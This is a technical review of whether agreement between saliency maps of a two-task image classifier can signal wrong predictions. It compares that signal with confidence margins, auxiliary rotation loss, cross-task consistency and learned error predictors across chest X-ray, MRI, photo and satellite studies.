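Enrichment was clearly informative in only one of the six rows, DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. Adding enrichment to the confidence score raised the failure AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. For DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment made failure detection worse.

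In Hanoi, a user who kept only the half of DenseNet's flags with the largest margins would have reduced the share of false flags from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, the half with the highest enrichment had a slightly higher share of false flags (64.8%) than the full set (63.6%).

Enrichment added almost no information beyond the margin, mainly because DenseNet's maps for false flags also lay on the chest. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence sits in the chest just as it does for a true one. Among flags, the absolute rank correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15, so enrichment did not duplicate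 the margin and could have added information, even though DenseNet's Grad-CAM map is a rearranged class score.

When the researchers gave the final layer random weights, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no rank correlation with the old ones for DenseNet (0.03) and a slightly negative one for ViT (−0.13), so maps that ignore the network do not explain the result. However, ViT's Grad-CAM maps were nearly uniform, so the researchers relied more on LIME and SHAP for that network. SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output compared with a set of other X-rays. With either method, ViT's enrichment had a failure AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site.

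#### A relation that reversed

For DenseNet, enrichment had a weight of −0.071 in the logistic model fitted at the NIH, because flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often false there at the same confidence. In Hanoi, such flags were more often correct. The negative weight therefore made the ranking worse, which explains the drop from 0.669 to 0.646.

The reversal also appeared with other map methods. On a smaller set of X-rays, the failure AUROC of LIME enrichment rose from 0.50 at the NIH to 0.60 in Hanoi, and that of SHAP enrichment from 0.45 to 0.56. Refitting the model with labelled cases from Hanoi gave enrichment a weight of +0.348 but still did not clearly help, as the failure AUROC rose by 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

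Much of the reversal probably comes from pooling different findings. At the NIH, median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. Suppose a network makes 100 flags of each kind at each of two hospitals, and every heart map has higher enrichment than every infiltration map. At the first hospital, 30 of the heart flags and 50 of the infiltration flags are correct. At the second, 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are correct. Even if enrichment is unrelated to correctness within each finding, its pooled failure AUROC is about 0.40 at the first hospital and 0.70 at the second.

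The real data fit this explanation. Chapagai and colleagues separately analyzed each pair of finding and site with at least 20 correct and 20 false flags. For DenseNet, enrichment was better than chance in 3 of 20 pairs, and the margin was better than chance in 14. For ViT, enrichment was better than chance in none of 23 pairs and worse than chance in 6, while the margin was better than chance in 18. DenseNet's median failure AUROC within findings was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

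Label errors could explain only some of the weak results. The NIH labels come from the text of radiology reports and contain errors, so some of the "false" flags probably mark real findings that the labels missed. A well-placed map on such an X-ray would lower the measured enrichment. DenseNet's enrichment was informative in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on each label. But the Stanford labels also come from a consensus of radiologists, and enrichment there was no better than chance for either network. Poor labels would not explain the weak results within findings in Hanoi either.

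Map agreement could have the same problem, because it would usually be higher for giraffes than for footballs whether or not the predictions are right. A rule tuned on one set of photographs could then rank predictions the wrong way on another. A careful test would also report the failure AUROC within each predicted class.

#### Missed findings

When a network calls a finding absent, it may have missed it. For these decisions, DenseNet's enrichment had a failure AUROC of 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. These values are well below 0.5, which means that concentrated maps were more common when the network had missed a finding. Chapagai and colleagues describe these cases as near misses, in which the network found evidence for the disease in the chest but too little to cross the threshold.

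Reversing the score, so that a more diffuse map counts as a sign of a correct prediction, changes these values to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78. The margin reached 0.83, 0.70 and 0.84, so the reversed score was about as good at Stanford but worse at the other two sites.

With the weights fitted at the NIH, adding enrichment raised the failure AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. Refitting the model with labelled cases from the new site helped in three instances, raising the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. DenseNet's weight on enrichment was −0.01 at the NIH but −0.50 and −0.71 after refitting, so the useful relation could not have been learned from the NIH data.

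This is the study's best result for saliency maps, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and requires labels from each new site. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those labels to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

The opposite results for present and absent findings also matter for two-headed networks with yes-or-no tasks. If the map of evidence for "pneumonia" highlights the expected place, that may be mildly reassuring when the answer is "yes" but a warning when it is "no". Analysing "yes" and "no" answers together could hide both effects.

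### How close the X-ray test comes to the claim

Enrichment is similar to agreement with an auxiliary map that is evenly bright across the chest and blank elsewhere. But the chest region came from a segmentation network, not from a second task learned by the same classifier, so the study is strong evidence by analogy against the per-image claim but doesn't test it directly.

In some ways, the chest region is a better standard than an auxiliary map such as a rotation map, which may not contain the area that matters for the classification. On average, the chest region contained between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked for a finding, so a saliency map outside it was very likely to be in the wrong place.

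A chest outline covers a very broad region, so if a patient has pneumonia in the right lung, a map that marks a harmless shadow in the left lung can still get a perfect score. An auxiliary task that depends on the precise location of the disease could catch this mistake. The maps of two heads also come from the same shared layers, so an unusual image might disturb both maps and make them differ, while a chest outline from a separate network would not reflect that disturbance.

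The radiologists' markings are a narrower standard for judging the maps, and they cover only findings that were actually present. For 827 marked findings on Stanford X-rays, the researchers checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked area.

| Network | All marked findings | Marked findings that the network flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 54.1% | 68.7% |
| ViT | 36.8% | 15.1% |

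For DenseNet, the maps were better placed when the network detected the finding than when it missed it, which is consistent with the per-image claim. For ViT, they were better placed when the network missed the finding. Part of this difference may come from which findings each network flagged, and Grad-CAM worked poorly on ViT. The comparison also leaves out false positives, because radiologists have nothing to mark when the disease is absent.

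On 520 of these findings, a second group of radiologists chose the point they considered most representative, and it lay inside the marked area 88.8% of the time. The saliency map's brightest point lay inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for ViT. A map can therefore miss the disease even when the network has detected it, so a badly placed map is only weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

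Disagreement between saliency methods might also signal a wrong prediction. For flags, the rank correlation between the enrichment of Grad-CAM and SHAP maps was between 0.66 and 0.79 for DenseNet, but the correlation between Grad-CAM and LIME was much lower for both networks. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether the methods disagreed more on wrong predictions, but they suggest that disagreement might behave differently from enrichment. Such a test would be closer in form to the two-task claim because it would compare two maps, although both maps would explain the same prediction.

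### Reports that wrong answers have different maps

Two studies describe visible differences between the maps of correct and incorrect predictions. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to classify brain MRI scans as healthy or as showing one of three kinds of tumour. When a network correctly and confidently predicted a tumour, the map highlighted the tumour. When a network was wrong, its attention "tended to scatter across the image or slide off the lesion entirely".

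If wrong predictions reliably had scattered maps, that would support the idea that differing maps indicate a mistake, because a scattered map is unlikely to match a well-placed auxiliary map. But Sharma did not measure the scatter. All eight published maps belong to correct predictions, and according to the caption, they do not support any quantitative claim. Each network was about 96% accurate on 1,112 test scans, so it made roughly 40 mistakes per training run. Five runs would have provided enough mistakes for a first measurement.

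Some maps of wrong predictions would probably look right, because in most mistakes the network confused glioma and meningioma, which are both tumours. Sharma adds that the network's output was already uncertain on the scans with scattered maps. Even a real difference between the maps might therefore add no information beyond the network's confidence.

Alam, Raff and Oates (2023), in *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations*, examined networks that count one to six simple shapes. The edges of the shapes determine how many there are, so it is clear what evidence a network should use. The researchers trained the same convolutional network with two losses, the usual cross-entropy loss and the HRR loss. The HRR loss gives each count its own long list of numbers and trains the network to reproduce the list for the correct count.

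After training both versions on outlined shapes, they compared saliency maps of correct and incorrect answers:

| Loss | Typical map when correct | Typical map when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Edges, the inside of shapes and the area around them | Often a bright "bridge" between two nearby shapes |
| HRR | Nearly complete edges, with noise around them | The inside of shapes, or broken edges |

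The bridge plausibly reflects a specific mistake, since a network that merges two shapes will miscount them. But Alam and colleagues support these descriptions only with example images. They did not score the maps or test whether the patterns could identify wrong answers. Shapes that are close together may also produce bridges in the maps of correct answers, in which case a bridge would show only that the image is difficult.

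The two rows also conflict, because brightness inside a shape is associated with mistakes by the HRR network but appears in the maps for nearly all of the cross-entropy network's correct answers. As with the X-rays, someone would have to learn separately for each network which maps suggest a mistake.

Other results from the same study show that a network can produce a well-placed map and still give a wrong answer. Alam and colleagues trained both versions on white circles on a black background and tested them on altered images. In their examples, the HRR network's maps were consistently more focused on the edges. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six counts.

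| Test images | HRR | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| White triangles on black | 75.7% | 45.2% |
| Black circles on white | 24.2% | 42.0% |

The network with the tidier maps was far more accurate on triangles but far less accurate when the colours were reversed, although its maps still concentrated on the edges. This shows that focusing on the edges was not enough to count the circles, but because the comparison is between networks, it does not show which of a single network's answers are wrong.

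Both studies resemble the experiment with artificial crosses by Viviano and colleagues, who found that saliency maps differed clearly between correct and incorrect predictions for the crosses but not for their X-rays. Testing whether maps are more useful for objects with definite locations would require measurements like those Chapagai and colleagues made.

### Training two map methods to agree

Different saliency methods can mark different regions for the same prediction, and earlier work had found that they differ more on difficult tasks. In *ATCON*, Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues (2022) suspected that such disagreement could result from badly learned features, and that making the methods agree might improve the network.

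They compared Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, both computed for the class the network predicted. The two maps have very different resolutions, so the procedure compares them indirectly:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map and a Guided Backpropagation map of the image.
2. Turn the Guided Backpropagation map into a mask, with values between 0 and 1, and multiply the image by it. This dims the regions that the map ignores.
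3. Run the network on the masked image and compute a second Grad-CAM map.
4. Measure the Pearson correlation between the two Grad-CAM maps and adjust the network's weights to raise it.

If the mask removes the regions that Grad-CAM marked in the original image, the second map will mark other regions and the correlation between the maps will be low. None of these steps uses a label, so the researchers applied the procedure after ordinary training, although they used labelled validation images to choose the best version of the network.

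They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs containing 20 kinds of object. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of the network's detections that are right and the share of the objects that it detects. The last column shows the results with integrated gradients, computed in five steps, instead of Guided Backpropagation.

| Training images per class | F1, ordinary training | F1, agreement with Guided Backpropagation | F1, agreement with integrated gradients |
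|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 51.6 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| 12 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| 135 | 77.6 | 77.3 | not tested |

With Guided Backpropagation, the gain was between 2.3 and 4.7 points when the network had at most eight images per class, and it disappeared at 16. Mirzazadeh and colleagues report similar performance with integrated gradients, but the table shows a gain of at most 1.7 points. This makes it doubtful that agreement between methods is useful in general. Guided Backpropagation's maps often resemble the edges in an image, so part of the benefit may come from steering the network towards clear outlines.

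The researchers also applied the method to short videos of hospital patients, in which a network had to recognise five kinds of event, such as chewing or a nurse rocking a baby. With 16 clips per class and self-supervised training beforehand, the average F1 score rose from 23.1 to 29.7. The score for rocking rose from 17.1 to 43.2, but the score for general care by nurses fell from 23.8 to 14.5. The network did not recognise patting before or after.

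The maps also improved slightly. For correctly detected objects in PASCAL VOC, the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and a box drawn around the object rose from 44.6% to 46.4% with two training images per class, and by a percentage point or less with larger training sets. In some examples, the map moved onto the right object but the network still gave the wrong label. The overlap figures cover only correct predictions, so they leave out these examples.

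Mirzazadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a network's map disagreement and its classification loss over 100 passes through the data in ordinary training. Each data point was a stage of training, not an image, so the correlation is not direct evidence that agreement can signal errors in individual predictions. Any two quantities that both fall as a network learns will be correlated in this way, even if disagreement is unrelated to which images the network gets wrong at any given stage.

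The correlation also depended heavily on how the researchers compared the maps. It ranged from −0.76 to 0.83 across twelve combinations of masking or resizing method and similarity measure. They chose the combination with the highest correlation for their method, which is reasonable for designing a loss but makes 0.83 an optimistic estimate.

The gains therefore suggest that when labels are scarce, making two explanations of the same prediction more alike can improve a network's average performance. They don't show that disagreement between the explanations identifies wrong predictions. Both maps also concern the same task. Maps for different tasks may differ because the tasks require different evidence, but there is less reason for two faithful explanations of the same prediction to differ.

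### What people can tell from maps

A person looking at a saliency map could notice details that a single score leaves out. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classification and related tasks. Of these, 47 compared people's performance with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 55% of those studies, worsened it in 30% and had no effect in 70%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could find different effects under different conditions. They don't reflect how large the effects were.

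Five studies asked people to predict whether a network's answer was right, the task closest to failure detection. Saliency maps helped in two studies and did not help in two others. In the fifth, they helped when the network was wrong but not when it was right. Some of the studies used networks that answer questions about pictures rather than ordinary classifiers.

Saliency maps were most consistently useful for finding a bias in the network. People who saw them were more likely to notice that a network relied on an artefact, and so to predict its mistakes on images containing that artefact. This is consistent with cases where a network uses something visibly separate from the object. Finding a bias also means judging the network's general behaviour, which a person can do from many examples.

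The results were worse for mistakes between similar classes. One network often confused two similar fox species, and maps did not help people learn which species it would choose. In other studies, maps led people to accept wrong answers. Müller suggests that maps failed in these studies because they looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. This explanation was proposed after the fact and not measured, but it matches the finding that correct and false flags on chest X-rays had similar enrichment.

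Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how well people could forecast a network's output. They showed 64 participants 14 photographs and asked whether a VGG16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in each. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images: six in which the network had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected an animal that was not there. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these images. Participants earned an extra 50 pence for every correct forecast.

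Participants who saw saliency maps forecast 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). On 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 correct forecasts instead of 7.7. Random guessing would get 7 right on average. The maps helped participants notice particular features the network was sensitive to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

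The participants did not see a map of the photograph they were judging, so the experiment tested whether maps teach people how a network generally behaves, not whether a map can show that the prediction it accompanies is wrong. The researchers did notice in pilot studies that maps of correctly detected animals were more informative than maps of mistakes. Like the observations about tumours and counting, this suggests that the two kinds of map differ but does not measure the difference.

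Maps can also make people worse at catching errors. In several studies that Müller reviewed, people with maps agreed with the network more often without becoming more accurate. They tended to infer that the answer was correct when a map marked an informative part of the image. In one study, maps made people agree more with the network's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones, the opposite of what a useful warning should do. In another, maps led medical experts to find disease in normal images.

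These studies tested how people react to a saliency map from one task. Users might take overlap between two tasks' maps as independent confirmation, even though both maps come from the same shared layers. Showing both maps could therefore increase trust in wrong answers, unless someone has first tested how well their agreement predicts correctness for that network and kind of image.

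## Other error signals in a network with two tasks

A two-headed network predicts the animal's name and the rotation in a single forward pass, so both outputs are available before any saliency map is computed. Several error signals need only those outputs or a few more forward passes. The table lists the extra computation each signal needs.

| Signal | Extra computation per image |
|---|---|
| Top probability or margin of the main head | None |
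| Rotation head's confidence on the image as received | None |
| Rotation head's loss over four angles | 3 forward passes |
| Agreement over K altered copies | K forward passes |
| Contradiction between the two outputs | None, or a network that converts one output into the other |
| Map agreement, Grad-CAM | 2 backward passes to a late layer |
| Map agreement, SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 50 forward and 100 backward passes |
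| Map agreement, integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 forward and 40 to 600 backward passes |

Grad-CAM takes little compute because its backward passes cover only the last few layers. The main question is therefore whether map agreement catches mistakes that the other signals miss.

### The main head's confidence

With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities or logits. It can distinguish predictions that have the same top probability. For example, if "giraffe" gets 0.5, the margin is 0.05 when "leopard" gets 0.45, but 0.4 when five other animals get 0.1 each.

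Test-time augmentation repeats the prediction on altered copies of the image, such as mirrored or cropped ones, and treats a change in the output as a warning. On the chest X-rays, however, adding mirror agreement to the margin changed the failure AUROC by less than 0.02 in either direction.

*Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) proposed a score called GradTrust that uses gradients without comparing maps. The method takes the ten classes with the highest logits and sets a target of 1 for all of them except the predicted class. The predicted class and all classes outside the ten get a target of 0. The method then computes the squared error between logits and targets, and the gradient of that error with respect to the last layer's weights. The score is the largest variance of any class's gradients divided by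 the average variance for the other likely classes. A high score means switching to another answer would take a large change in the weights.

The last layer is linear, which simplifies the score considerably. If h is the list of features entering that layer, zᵢ the logit of class i and tᵢ its target, the gradient for the weights of class i is proportional to

(zᵢ − tᵢ) · h

Its variance is (zᵢ − tᵢ)² times the variance of h, up to a constant, and the variance of h cancels in the ratio. (The published formula appears to square the gradients first, which changes the exponent but not the cancellation.) GradTrust therefore depends only on the logits, and a user could compute it without a backward pass. If the logits are 10 for "giraffe", 5 for "leopard" and 3 for "zebra", the differences from the targets are 10, 4 and 2, so the score is 100 divided by the average of 16 and 4, which is 10. If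 the leopard logit rises to 9, the score falls to 2.9. GradTrust is related to the margin and, unlike a saliency map, cannot contain information about the layout of the features.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 14 networks. They sorted predictions into percentiles by each score, plotted accuracy against percentile and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the results for five of the networks.

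| Network | Top probability | Negative log-likelihood | Margin | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| ViT-b-16 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Swin-b | 86.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

GradTrust beat top probability on all 14 networks, but the margin beat GradTrust on five, including three of the four most accurate. According to the paper's text, top probability always lost to the margin and to the negative log-likelihood, but EfficientNet-v2 is an exception to both.

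The reported areas also can't be read as failure AUROCs. The negative log-likelihood of the predicted class is −log p, where p is the top probability, so the two scores should rank images identically once the sign is reversed, but their areas differ by ten points on AlexNet. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute such differences to the way the logarithm stretches the distances between scores, but distances don't affect a ranking. Either the area depends on more than the order of the images, or the likelihood used the true label, which nobody has when the classifier is in use.

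### The auxiliary head's loss

The rotation loss needs no human label, so a user can compute it on every new image. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave an early version of the label-free loss:

L(x) = ¼ Σᵣ −log p(r | x rotated by r), for r = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°

If the head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on the four copies, the loss is 0.20. If it can only guess, every probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39.

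Their rotation head used the same final features as the classifier. Training with it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5% on ordinary images, and from 72.3% to 76.9% on average across 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. They argue that a zebra's stripes may be enough to identify the animal but not to tell whether it is upside down, so the rotation task makes the network learn shape as well.

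Hendrycks and colleagues report that rotation prediction also made unfamiliar images easier to detect, especially ones that resemble the training images, and that self-supervised techniques could do this better than fully supervised ones. Neither these findings nor the gain in accuracy shows whether a high rotation loss indicates a wrong answer.

Footballs are as much of a problem here as for rotation maps, because a football's loss is about 1.39 however easily the main head recognises it.

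Najjar, Alshbib and Dengel (2025), in *Can Multitask Learning Enhance Model Explainability?*, trained networks on satellite images to predict extra data, such as elevation or crop type, as auxiliary tasks instead of receiving it as input. They then examined whether errors in the auxiliary and main tasks occurred together, and used the auxiliary predictions to explain errors in the main task.

One network classified land cover across Europe and also predicted elevation, climate zone, season and weather. On a tenth of the test set, the correlation between its land-cover error and its error on any auxiliary task never exceeded 0.23 during training, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. In the examples the researchers examined, land-cover and elevation errors tended to coincide along riverbanks and the edges of terrain. Where many kinds of land cover were mixed but elevation was stable,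 only the land-cover errors were scattered.

A second network predicted crop yields in Argentina from satellite data and also classified the crop. The researchers sampled 300 correctly classified and 300 misclassified pixels from each of two soybean fields. The yield error was generally larger for the misclassified pixels, but in one field this difference appeared mainly early in training. The network classified about 99.4% of test pixels correctly, so misclassifications could help find only a small share of yield errors.

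These comparisons use the true auxiliary answer, so most of them can explain a mistake only after the fact. But some auxiliary answers are known when the model is used. The date of a satellite image gives the season and its location gives the climate zone, so a user could compute the model's errors on those tasks without knowing the land cover. With correlations this low, those errors would be only a weak warning that the land-cover prediction is wrong.

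Good performance on the auxiliary task also does not guarantee better predictions on the main task. *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* concludes that poor auxiliary performance was not why some of its networks failed to improve at diagnosis.

### When two outputs contradict each other

If one network detects a ball and another estimates a flat surface in the same place, at least one of them is wrong. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) used this example in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* to introduce a general method. A network can predict the direction of each surface directly from a photograph, or it can predict depth, which a second network then converts into surface direction. The two results should match.

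Let f₁ and f₂ predict two tasks from the image x, let y₁ and y₂ be the true answers, and let g convert the first task's output into the second's. The basic training loss is

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |g(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| + |f₂(x) − y₂|

The middle term doesn't include the true answer, so it can also be computed on new images. Zamir and colleagues extended the idea to many paths that end in the same task and measured how much the paths' predictions vary, which they call consistency energy. It correlated with the actual error at 0.67 and separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.95 (this AUROC does not measure how well it detects wrong predictions).

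This is stronger evidence than anything available for map agreement, and it supports the general idea that disagreement between tasks can reveal errors. But it comes from separate networks with outputs such as depth, which have a value at every pixel. A prediction through seven intermediate tasks, as in one of the paper's examples, takes 14 network passes. Zamir and colleagues expect the paths to be informative because each uses different cues. Two heads on shared layers benefit less from this, since a fault in the shared features affects both.

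Sharing layers doesn't make outputs consistent either. Zamir and colleagues observed this in their experiments, and *TriangleNet* (2022) adds explicit consistency constraints because ordinary multi-task training doesn't enforce consistency. Contradictions therefore occur in two-headed networks, and a user can look for them without gradients. For instance, *Enhancing medical explainability in deep learning for age-related macular degeneration diagnosis* describes a network that diagnoses the eye disease and outlines its lesions. If such a network reported the disease but outlined no lesion, a doctor would have a reason to check the image.

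A network's two predictions can be consistent and still be wrong. The third satellite network in the study by Najjar and colleagues predicted one of 15 tree genera as its main task and one of nine broader forest types as an auxiliary task. When it got the genus wrong, the predicted genus usually still belonged to the predicted forest type, both early in training and when the network performed best. Checking for contradictions would therefore miss more than half of the genus errors. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the genus was right and the forest type wrong, because those two predictions always conflict.

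An animal label and a rotation label cannot contradict each other, because software rotates giraffes and leopards by the same four angles. The two tasks are therefore statistically independent, so the method of Zamir and colleagues, which requires dependent tasks, does not apply. The best argument for comparing saliency maps in such a network is that the maps can differ even when the answers cannot conflict. But the independence also weakens this argument, because it removes one reason to expect the two heads to need the same evidence.

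### Predicting one task's errors from several

Instead of choosing one signal, a separate network can learn to combine them. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *See Yourself in Others*, did this for street scenes, using networks for segmentation, depth and surface direction. Each task i supplies an uncertainty map Uᵢ, with one value per pixel. A further network looks at the photograph and all the predictions, and gives every pixel a weight Wᵢ for each task. The predicted error is

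E = Σᵢ WᵢUᵢ

Training the weights requires the true errors, which came from 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images. The trained weights can then be used without labels, but only by running every task's network and estimating its uncertainty.

The researchers measured the correlation between predicted and actual error across pixels. For segmentation, it was 0.494 when the weights used segmentation alone, 0.609 with depth added and 0.649 with surface direction as well. Adding a fourth task, separating individual objects, lowered it to 0.641. At a true positive rate of 95%, adding depth also cut the false positive rate from 57% to 28%.

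Those figures use SynBoost, a method that compares the photograph with one rebuilt from the segmentation. The next table gives the correlation for other measures of segmentation uncertainty, each alone and combined with the other tasks. The night-time photographs come from a dataset that the weights had not been trained on.

| Segmentation uncertainty | Cityscapes, alone | Cityscapes, combined | Night, alone | Night, combined |
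|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 0.450 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.238 |
| Entropy | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.578 | 0.544 |
| Gap between top probabilities | 0.527 | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.497 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.249 | 0.576 | −0.128 | 0.101 |

Entropy is calculated directly from the segmentation network's probabilities. By itself it did better than SynBoost, and much better than Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the forward pass with random connections switched off. Combining tasks still helped on Cityscapes, although for entropy the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the other tasks and how much from learning weights from the image. At night, entropy alone had a higher correlation than the combination, but the combination had a larger area under the precision-recall curve for errors (0.867 against 0.830).

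The benefit also depended on choosing weights separately for each pixel. When the network used the same weights within each patch of 128 by 128 pixels, leaving only four weights per task for each image, the correlation for segmentation fell from 0.649 to 0.437, slightly below SynBoost alone. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so it may gain less from a second task than segmentation did.

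### Where the tasks part ways

Confidence, auxiliary loss and contradictions between labels can all suggest that an answer is doubtful, but none of them points to a place in the picture. Two saliency maps can. Dividing each map by its total and subtracting one from the other gives

D = M₁/ΣM₁ − M₂/ΣM₂

which is positive where the main head's map is relatively stronger and negative where the auxiliary head's is. For the three-by-three "giraffe" and rotation maps, D is +0.19 on the animal's head and −0.23 on its legs. The cosine of 0.74 summarises the same two maps without showing either difference.

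Suppose a network detects pneumonia and, as a second task, whether an X-ray was taken from the front or the back. On X-rays from one hospital, the pneumonia map marks a metal token in the corner, while the map for the second task marks the shoulder blades. Someone who sees the same bright corner in D on 20 X-rays can guess that the network is using the token to predict pneumonia, then cover the token and check whether the predictions change.

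This may not improve an automatic score. If the token is on every X-ray from that hospital, agreement is low for both right and wrong predictions, much as the biased smile classifier's maps missed the mouth on nearly every face. The person succeeds because they know a metal token isn't a symptom, and an agreement score can't reflect that knowledge.

Looking for faults in this way also doesn't require maps for every image. Drawing Grad-CAM maps for both tasks on 50 images out of 1,000 takes 100 backward passes instead of 2,000. The sample should include some confident predictions from each hospital, not only those with the smallest margins, because a network that relies on a token can be very confident.
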